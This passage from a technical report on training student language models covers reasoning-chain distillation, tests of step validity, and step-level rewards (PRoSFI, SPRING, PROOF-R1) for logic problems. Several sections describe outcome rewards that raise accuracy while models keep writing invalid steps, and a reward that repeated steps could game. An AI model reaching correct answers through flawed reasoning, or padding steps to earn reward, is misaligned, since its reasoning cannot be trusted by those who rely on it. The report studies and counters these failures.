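Another explanation is that students learn more easily from text that resembles their own. Chandra and colleagues estimated the resemblance from the student's loss at the start of training, which is lower for text the student can predict more easily. The loss was 0.86 for human-written solutions and between 0.55 and 0.59 for everything Gemma had written. They also had Gemma paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. Training on the paraphrases raised accuracy on MATH from 17 to 20 per cent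 for Gemma-2-2B and from 30 to 37 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. No other training data raised the larger model's accuracy as much.

Style can't explain all the differences in accuracy, however. The completely flawed chains were about as easy for the student to predict as the chains with correct answers, with starting losses of 0.59 and 0.57, but training on the flawed chains led to 8 per cent accuracy, compared with 23 per cent for the chains with correct answers. The paraphrases also barely changed how predictable the solutions were, so something else in the rewording, such as clearer explanations, may have helped.

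Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, tested the role of reasoning style in coding. The training data consisted of 5,000 examples of Anthropic's Fable 5 model working as a coding agent. Wang kept the prompts and answers but had a Qwen model write new reasoning in the style of the Qwen family, which includes the student, Qwen3.5-9B. The table gives the student's accuracy on two sets of programming problems.

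| Reasoning | Answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 64.6 | 52.4 |
| Rewritten in Qwen style | Fable 5 | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0 | 24.6 |
| Rewritten by another method | GPT-6.1-SOL | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| Rewritten in Qwen style | GPT-6.1-SOL | 59.2 | 60.1 |

With Fable 5's answers, the rewritten reasoning added 3.7 points on HumanEval+ and 7.1 on MBPP+. The HumanEval+ gain is hard to trust, because Wang trained each student only once and scores on that benchmark moved a lot during training. Partway through, the student trained on Fable 5's own reasoning was 10 points ahead there, but it later fell to 33.5 per cent and then recovered. On MBPP+, the student trained on the rewritten reasoning was ahead at every checkpoint.

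Style doesn't easily explain the third row. Qwen3.8-Max comes from the student's own family and wrote its own reasoning, but the student did far worse with it. Wang attributes this to weaker answers and to students' tendency to repeat themselves after training on a model that had learned from other models. The much larger gap between the last two rows comes from the reasoning alone, since the answers are the same. But Wang acknowledges that the two rewriting methods differ in more than style. The reasoning from the other method often restated the answer instead of deriving it.

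Nobody checked whether the rewritten steps were correct. A separate model rated only how authentic they looked, and the Qwen model that wrote them had been given the answer. The paper also promotes a service that sells such data. Its results are reasonable evidence that the wording of a chain affects a student model's accuracy at coding, but they don't show that wording can make up for invalid steps.

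How predictable a student model finds a text may be a poor guide to how much the text will help it. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had several models write text without any prompt and trained a small student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on it. The student gained most from its own text, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same generation, and then text from the newer and stronger Qwen3-8B. Text from a Llama model helped least and often did harm. Yet at the highest temperature, the student found the Llama text and its own text almost equally predictable, with average losses of 9.01 and 9.10 per token. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that the match between the two models matters, but that average predictability doesn't measure it. Their data was ordinary text rather than reasoning chains, so the result may not carry over.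 Training a small student on a sample from each possible teacher is a safer way to choose a teacher than comparing the student's losses.

The remaining explanation is that a chain gives the student more computation before it answers, whatever the chain contains. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer output allows more of it. The experiments give this explanation little support. Blank chains did no better than labels alone in the study by Zhu, Xu and colleagues. On the school-level word problems, swapped and fully shuffled chains were both worse than no chain. In these tests, the benefit depended on the content of the chains, but the students were small or old, and larger models may make better use of meaningless tokens.

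### Errors that the teacher repeats

The researchers made most of the artificial errors in these experiments at random, by changing digits, borrowing chains and replacing steps. A teacher, however, often repeats the same kinds of error.

Whether the teacher's mistakes vary or repeat can decide what the student learns. Suppose that, at some point in problems like Mara's, 40 per cent of the training chains take a valid step and 60 per cent take an invalid one. If the invalid chains are spread evenly over six different mistakes, each mistake appears in only 10 per cent of the chains, so a student that picks the most probable continuation will take the valid step. If all the invalid chains reverse premise 3 instead, 60 per cent of the chains contain "so Mara is in the choir", and the student learns to write that.

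An answer filter can make the errors more uniform, because it keeps the mistakes that lead to the correct label and removes many of the others. The student may still score well on similar problems, where the same mistake again gives the correct answer, but its accuracy will drop on problems where the mistake gives a wrong one. For example, a student that has learned to reverse premise 3 will answer True when asked whether Mara is in the choir, but the correct answer is Unknown. A test for this harm therefore needs problems on which the teacher's usual mistakes give the wrong answer.

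Poesia and colleagues' experiment with LogicGuide comes closest to measuring the harm from flawed chains, since it used True-or-False logic problems and the model's own chains. Filtering chains by the answer alone made the model up to 6 points less accurate than keeping only certified proofs.

A cheaper approach is to keep all the chains and give doubtful ones less influence. Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, weight each training example $i$ by how well the student predicts its chain and its answer:

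$$w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{L_r + L_a + |L_r - L_a|}{\tau}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{2\max(L_r, L_a)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $L_r$ is the student's loss on the chain, $L_a$ is its loss on the answer, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ. The simpler form on the right shows that only the larger loss counts, so an example loses influence if the student predicts either its chain or its answer poorly. On BIG-Bench Hard, the weighting raised accuracy from 58.5 to 60.9 per cent for LLaMA-2-7B and from 72.5 to 74.1 per cent for Mistral-7B. The gain may come partly from favoring chains in a familiar style.

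This method should reduce the influence of chains that don't lead to their answers, such as the one that describes an airport and then chooses the train station, but it offers little protection against a fallacy that recurs across chains. Once a chain includes the claims that Mara is in the choir and that all choir members passed, "True" is easy to predict, so $L_a$ is low. The more often the teacher repeats the mistake, the more predictable it becomes to the student, so $L_r$ also falls and the flawed chains gain influence during training.

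## Training a model to write valid steps and testing whether it does

A student's accuracy measures how often it reaches the right answer, so a developer who wants valid reasoning also has to test the steps it writes. In tests of students trained on correct proofs and of models trained with reinforcement learning, accuracy and the validity of the steps often changed by very different amounts.

### Tests for a whole solution

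Zhou and colleagues apply their tests, called FineLogic, to complete solutions. A solution passes the validity test if every step follows from the statements it cites. It passes the relevance test if each conclusion except the last is used in a later step, and the atomicity test if every step applies a single rule. The solution that puts Mara in the choir fails the validity test because of one step, but it passes the relevance test because the last step uses the invalid conclusion.

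A program can test relevance by looking for each step's number in the citations of later steps. For the other two tests, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge. To test validity, they gave it a step's conclusion and the statements the step cites, and asked whether the statements entail the conclusion. The judge could answer only true or false. It was right on more than 98 per cent of 200 hand-checked steps.

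A judge's small errors add up when every step has to pass. If the judge wrongly rejects 2 per cent of valid steps, it accepts a valid ten-step solution 82 per cent of the time and a valid twenty-step solution only 67 per cent of the time. A model that writes longer solutions therefore gets a lower score even if its steps are just as good. An accuracy of 98 per cent also means little without knowing how many of the 200 steps were invalid. If only four were, a judge that always answered "true" would also be 98 per cent accurate.

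Newer judges make few mistakes when they read formulas. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a sample of 2,000 steps. Solvers had found 1,185 of them valid and 772 invalid. GPT-5.5 accepted all the valid steps and only two of the invalid ones. It did not have to interpret English sentences, which a judge is more likely to get wrong.

### Four ways to write the same proof

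Zhou and colleagues used their tests to find out which kind of written proof best teaches a student model. They took 9,500 FLD problems with up to 15 steps and 3,200 PrOntoQA problems with three steps. They then converted the stored proofs into four formats, using GPT-4.1 to write a small part of the text.

| Format | How it would treat the problem about Mara |
|---|---|
| Natural language | "Mara is a violinist and all violinists can read music, so Mara can read music." |
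| Structured symbols | Defines $m$ as Mara and $V(x)$ as "$x$ is a violinist", translates every premise, then reasons in formulas |
| Filtered symbols | The same, but without premise 3, which the proof does not need |
| Direct symbols | Writes the formulas at once, without defining the symbols |

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on each format. The table gives Llama's results as percentages. Multi-LogiEval and FOLIO were not in the training data. The last three columns give the share of solutions that passed each test.

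| Llama-3.1-8B | FLD | PrOntoQA | FOLIO | Multi-LogiEval | All steps valid | All steps used | All steps atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain prompt | 31.7 | 64.6 | 54.7 | 40.5 | – | – | – |
| Untrained, few-shot prompt | 41.0 | 48.9 | 46.5 | 59.4 | 4.5 | 17.4 | 1.6 |
| Natural language | 67.5 | 99.6 | 57.1 | 71.3 | 40.9 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Structured symbols | 63.2 | 99.8 | 56.2 | 59.7 | 35.0 | 15.4 | 24.7 |
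| Filtered symbols | 66.7 | 91.0 | 54.7 | 50.8 | 21.8 | 16.9 | 12.4 |
| Direct symbols | 52.8 | 98.8 | 48.3 | 53.9 | 33.7 | 10.2 | 25.1 |

Training on natural-language proofs raised Llama's accuracy on FLD from 31.7 to 67.5 per cent and its share of wholly valid solutions from 4.5 to 40.9 per cent. Only 7.6 per cent of solutions from the much larger GPT-4o, given a few-shot prompt, were wholly valid. If the validity and FLD figures describe the same problems, at least 39 per cent of the trained Llama's correct answers had at least one invalid step in their reasoning.

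Part of the gain in validity probably comes from learning to cite every premise a step uses. With a few-shot prompt, DeepSeek-R1 answered 77 per cent of the FLD problems correctly, but only 13.1 per cent of its solutions passed the validity test. It seems unlikely that a model this accurate reasons badly five times out of six. A judge that sees only the cited statements rejects a sound step if its citation is incomplete, and a student model trained on thousands of complete citations learns not to leave premises out.

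Training on symbols made it easier to keep steps small. About a quarter of Llama's solutions passed the atomicity test after training on structured or direct symbols, compared with 13 per cent after training on natural language. For Qwen, training on structured symbols also produced more wholly valid solutions than training on natural language (35.3 against 27.6 per cent), but much lower accuracy on FLD (about 55 against 71 per cent).

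Llama used fewer of its own conclusions after training on natural language, even though the proofs it was trained on use every step. Zhou and colleagues suggest that natural language leaves room for exploratory or wordy steps. The trained model may also write longer solutions, which are more likely to include an unused step.

The benefits carried over only partly to other datasets. Natural-language proofs raised Llama's score on Multi-LogiEval by 12 points over few-shot prompting, while structured symbols made almost no difference. On FOLIO, which consists of human-written problems, the best of the four formats beat the plain prompt by 2.4 points, or about five problems out of 203. Qwen's best FOLIO score, 69.1 per cent, came from a prompting method that involved no training.

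The researchers also tested proofs of 16 to 19 steps, longer than any in the training data. Llama scored 62.5 per cent after training on filtered symbols, 58.5 after structured symbols and 46.0 after natural language. Qwen did best after natural language, scoring 52.5 per cent, compared with 45.0 after filtered symbols and 34.0 after structured symbols. Half of these problems are provable and half refutable, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent. Apart from Llama's two symbolic versions, the students scored near or below that level, so they had learned little that worked on proofs this long.

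Zhou and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to predict, for example, which steps were derivable next. For Llama, the score on this task rose from 32.0 to 51.5 per cent after natural-language training, while for Qwen it barely changed. Training also did little to make the final answer predictable earlier in the solution. The models seem to have become better at working through the steps rather than at guessing the final answer in advance.

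Every proof in this experiment came from a program or was based on one that did, and no student trained on teacher-written chains filtered only by their final answers. The results therefore show what correct proofs can achieve, but not how much a developer gains by replacing filtered chains with correct proofs.

### Earlier results with human and program-written proofs

Yu and colleagues, who collected the human-written P-FOLIO proofs, trained Llama-3-8B on about 1,000 FOLIO problems, either with the proofs or with labels alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

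| Test | Before training | Labels only | Labels and proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 54.1 | 70.2 | 76.3 |
| BirdElectricity | 57.5 | 60.8 | 66.7 |
| PrOntoQA | 64.9 | 76.1 | 80.6 |
| bAbI deduction | 75.7 | 85.1 | 87.9 |

The paper reports gains of 10 per cent or more on the three other datasets, which is roughly the improvement over the untrained model. The proofs added 3 to 6 points over training with labels alone. They also improved the smaller Flan-T5-Large by 2 to 8 points.

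Yu and colleagues also checked the reasoning of GPT-4, which they prompted but did not train. It answered 65.2 per cent of the problems correctly and gave a correct proof for 58.2 per cent, so about one in nine of its correct answers came from faulty reasoning. Putting 60 human-written proofs in the prompt raised its accuracy to 80.6 per cent, a larger improvement than either student gained from the proofs in training.

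In 2024, Morishita and colleagues trained models with up to 70 billion parameters on the program-generated proofs of FLD×2. They report gains of up to 30 points on logic benchmarks and up to 10 points on mathematics and code. They also found that preventing forgetting during training was critical, probably because the invented facts in such a corpus can displace true ones learned earlier.

Morishita and colleagues also designed their corpus to teach student models not to draw conclusions from incomplete premises. In preliminary experiments, models that had learned to apply a rule with two conditions often applied it when only one was met. Given "everyone who can read music and owns a metronome passed" and "Mara can read music", such a model would conclude that Mara passed. The researchers therefore added distractors that fall just short of what a proof needs.

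### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

After supervised fine-tuning, developers often train the student further with reinforcement learning. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The student writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and solution $i$, with reward $r_i$, receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

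An outcome reward gives the same score to every solution with the right answer. If some solutions in a group reach the wrong answer, training makes all the right-answer solutions more probable, including those that contain an invalid step. Once every solution reaches the right answer, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the student learns nothing more from that problem. If it still tends to write invalid steps by then, that tendency will remain.

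Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, train models to write programs for a solver instead of proofs, using a reward that discourages guessing. For a yes-or-no question, part of the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and slightly less than −1 for a wrong answer, so a blind guess scores worse on average than "I don't know". This part of the reward cannot distinguish a valid solution from an invalid one with the same correct answer.

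*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* presents PRoSFI, a step reward for logic problems. The model first reasons in ordinary language and then lists its steps in a fixed format. Each entry has an identifier, the statements it depends on (at most four), one conclusion written as a formula, and the name of a rule. The last entry must be one of the answer options. A prover then tests whether each conclusion follows, and the whole solution receives a single reward:

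| Solution | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, all steps verified | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, some steps not verified | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer, correct format | 0.1 |
| Wrong format or other failure | 0.0 |

Suppose all eight solutions in a group have the correct answer, but only two pass the step check. The mean reward is 0.475. The two that pass get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so the student still learns to prefer valid steps when all its answers are correct.

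The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 ProverQA problems, leaving out those labeled Uncertain. They also had the model write complete proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. The table shows the percentage of test solutions with a correct answer and the percentage with both a correct answer and valid reasoning. The extra problems are harder than any in training.

| Training | Hard: correct | Hard: correct and valid | Extra: correct | Extra: correct and valid |
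|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 9.0 | – | – |
| Outcome reward | 91.3 | 22.0 | 87.0 | 11.9 |
| Lean proofs | 92.3 | 33.1 | 83.2 | 10.5 |
| PRoSFI | 93.0 | 76.1 | 91.9 | 56.1 |

The outcome reward nearly doubled the share of correct answers on the hard problems, but three quarters of those correct answers relied on flawed reasoning. In one flawed solution, the model inferred "not self-centered" from "community-oriented", and then "selfless" from "not self-centered", although no premise connects them. PRoSFI reached about the same accuracy, and 18 per cent of its correct answers relied on flawed reasoning.

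These figures also show that using an outcome-trained model as a teacher is risky, because the training can make it better at reaching the right answer without a valid argument. Before training, solutions with invalid reasoning reached the correct answer 41 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a coin toss would. After training with the outcome reward, they did so 89 per cent of the time. Estimating the share of invalid solutions from the pass rate, on the assumption that half of them reach the correct answer, would give 10 per cent for this model. The measured share was 76 per cent.

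A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged validity in this experiment, and the researchers checked only 20 of its verdicts by hand. They agreed with all ten verdicts on outcome-trained solutions but considered two of the ten on PRoSFI solutions too strict. The model had rejected one of those solutions for an unnecessary premise and the other for a misnamed rule. The true gap between the two rewards may therefore be slightly larger than the table shows, though 20 verdicts are too few to be sure.

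The reward may not explain the whole gap. The PRoSFI model also listed its steps in the structured format, which the outcome-trained model did not use, and writing out dependencies and formulas may itself improve the reasoning. The researchers report no run that combines this format with an outcome reward. The PRoSFI model also received every premise as a formula alongside the English sentence, so it didn't have to translate the problem.

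The gap was smaller on Knights and Knaves puzzles. With three people, 68.6 per cent of the outcome-trained model's solutions were correct and valid, compared with 90.3 per cent for PRoSFI. With eight people, one more than in any training puzzle, the figures were 47.9 and 80.9 per cent. Both models almost always gave the correct answer. An outcome reward is probably a better guide to valid reasoning here because a full list of roles is hard to guess.

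### Rewarding only new conclusions

If a model is rewarded for every valid step, it could write "Mara can read music" in ten different wordings and get credit for ten steps. SPRING, a method that Ali and colleagues published in September 2026, avoids this by rewarding only novel steps, meaning those that add something to the clues and earlier conclusions.

The model writes the clues as formulas, then alternates between explanations in ordinary language and conclusions that Z3 can test. If the clues are consistent and lead to a unique answer, the reward is

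$$R = 0.15\,p + 0.10\,f + 0.60\,a + (0.5 + 0.5\,a)\,(0.40\,n + 0.30\,s - 0.15\,k).$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the output can be parsed, $f$ is 1 if it has the right format, and $a$ measures whether the answer is correct. The other terms measure how much the steps add ($n$), whether they are consistent with the final answer ($s$), and how often they contradict earlier statements ($k$). A correct answer scores up to 0.85 with no credit for its steps and 1.55 with full credit. A wrong answer scores at most 0.60.

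The table shows the percentage of ZebraLogic grid puzzles that each model solved completely. The outcome-reward column gives the better of two prompts.

| Model | Outcome reward | SPRING without the novelty term | SPRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6 | 19.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3 | 61.4 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 |

SPRING beat the outcome reward by 6 to 15 points. It also led by 8 to 16 points on Knights and Knaves and by 5 to 11 on AR-LSAT. But without the novelty term, three of the four models solved fewer grid puzzles than with an outcome reward alone, so developers who add a step reward need to check that it doesn't make the answers worse.

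Ali and colleagues also examined the steps that Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote. The novelty term shortened successful solutions from 35 to 22 steps on average. It mainly removed padding from these solutions, since 98 per cent of their readable steps were valid even without it. When the model failed to solve a puzzle, the term reduced the number of steps from 49 to 9 and the number of contradictions per 100 steps from 6.8 to 0.5.

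Ali and colleagues don't report such figures for the outcome-trained models, so their results don't show whether SPRING made the steps more valid than an outcome reward would have. Z3 also tests each step against all the translated clues, so it can accept a conclusion the model reached for the wrong reason.

### Making each step cite its support

PROOF-R1, Zhang and colleagues' method, also from September 2026, tests the reason given for each step. Each step must cite the statements it uses and name one rule from a short list. It may cite only premises and earlier conclusions that passed the check. Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows from the cited statements alone, and a program tests whether the named rule fits and whether the step adds anything new.

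Each step gets its own score, where PRoSFI gives one reward to the whole solution. The flawed solution about Mara would score roughly as follows:

| Step | Finding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mara can read music (premises 4 and 1) | Follows, and the rule fits | 1.0 |
| 2. Mara is in the choir (step 1 and premise 3) | Does not follow | 0.1 |
| 3. All choir members passed (premises 3 and 2) | Follows, but the list has no rule for joining two general statements | 0.3 |
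| 4. Mara passed (steps 2 and 3) | Cites step 2, which failed | At most 0.1 |

Only steps that support a correct answer get credit for it. A program finds these steps by following the citations from the final answer back to the premises. If the model had added that Mara is a choir member or a violinist but never used this, that step would get no credit for the correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions without the step check, in which the reward depended only on the answer. These versions used the same output format, so the comparison is cleaner than in the PRoSFI experiment. The table gives percentages for hard ProverQA problems. The last two columns count individual steps, not whole solutions.

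| Model | Training | Correct answers | Valid steps | Steps that fit their named rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Without step check | 37.9 | 40.2 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full PROOF-R1 | 44.9 | 58.7 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Without step check | 90.3 | 82.5 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Full PROOF-R1 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 90.2 |

For the stronger model, the step check raised the share of correct answers by 2 points, the share of valid steps by 11 and the share of steps that fit their rule by 32. The check added little training time. Qwen3-8B took 4.9 hours per 100 updates with it, compared with 4.7 hours for ordinary GRPO.

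PROOF-R1's 93.6 per cent is the share of individual steps that are valid, whereas PRoSFI's 76.1 per cent counts whole solutions, so the figures do not show that PROOF-R1 does better. If errors were independent, 93.6 per cent step validity would leave only 59 per cent of eight-step solutions valid throughout.

The two papers also disagree about how well such training works on Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt PRoSFI from its description because its code was not available. In their experiments with this model, every method except PROOF-R1 got at most about 40 per cent of the hard ProverQA answers right, whereas the PRoSFI paper reports 93 per cent. Zhang and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and generated far fewer solutions during training, which may explain some of the difference. Until someone reproduces the higher figure, a developer shouldn't count on getting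 it from a small model.

PROOF-R1 also improved steps on datasets outside its training data. Training Qwen3-8B on ProverQA with this method raised its share of valid steps from 77.1 to 97.6 per cent on ProofWriter and from 64.5 to 82.6 per cent on 51 FOLIO problems. Supervised fine-tuning on verified ProverQA proofs lowered the share to 64.7 per cent on ProofWriter and left it almost unchanged on FOLIO, at 63.2 per cent. Imitating valid proofs may teach a student model the style of one dataset, while a step reward also corrects the mistakes the student tends to make.

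As in PRoSFI, the model received the premises as both sentences and formulas, so the results don't show how well the method works when a model has to translate the premises into formulas first.

### A test plan for a new dataset

After generating reasoning chains for a logic dataset and checking their steps, a developer can train a few small student models and compare them to see whether the checking was worthwhile.

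1. **Compare with answer-filtered data of equal size.** For each problem with a chain that passed the step check, pick one chain at random from all those that reached the label, whether or not its steps passed. Train one student on the checked chains and another on the random ones. Both then see the same problems and the same number of chains, so a difference between them comes from the check. A third student, trained on labels alone, shows whether the chains help at all. Train each student several times, because results vary between runs.

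2. **Hold out longer proofs.** If the training problems need up to five steps, test on problems that need six to ten and report the accuracy for each length. Use equal numbers of each label, and compare the results with what guessing would achieve.

3. **Test on another dataset.** It should have different wording and preferably human authors, as FOLIO does. With about 200 problems, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of 7 points in either direction, so a gain of 2 or 3 points on a set of this size is weak evidence.

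4. **Check the steps of a random sample.** Draw about 200 of each student's solutions without looking at the answers first. Use a solver where formulas exist and a language-model judge elsewhere, and have a person review some of the steps that the judge accepted as well as some that it rejected. Report the share of solutions in which every step is valid, both for the whole sample and for those with correct answers. Count incomplete citations separately from steps that do not follow even from the full set of premises.
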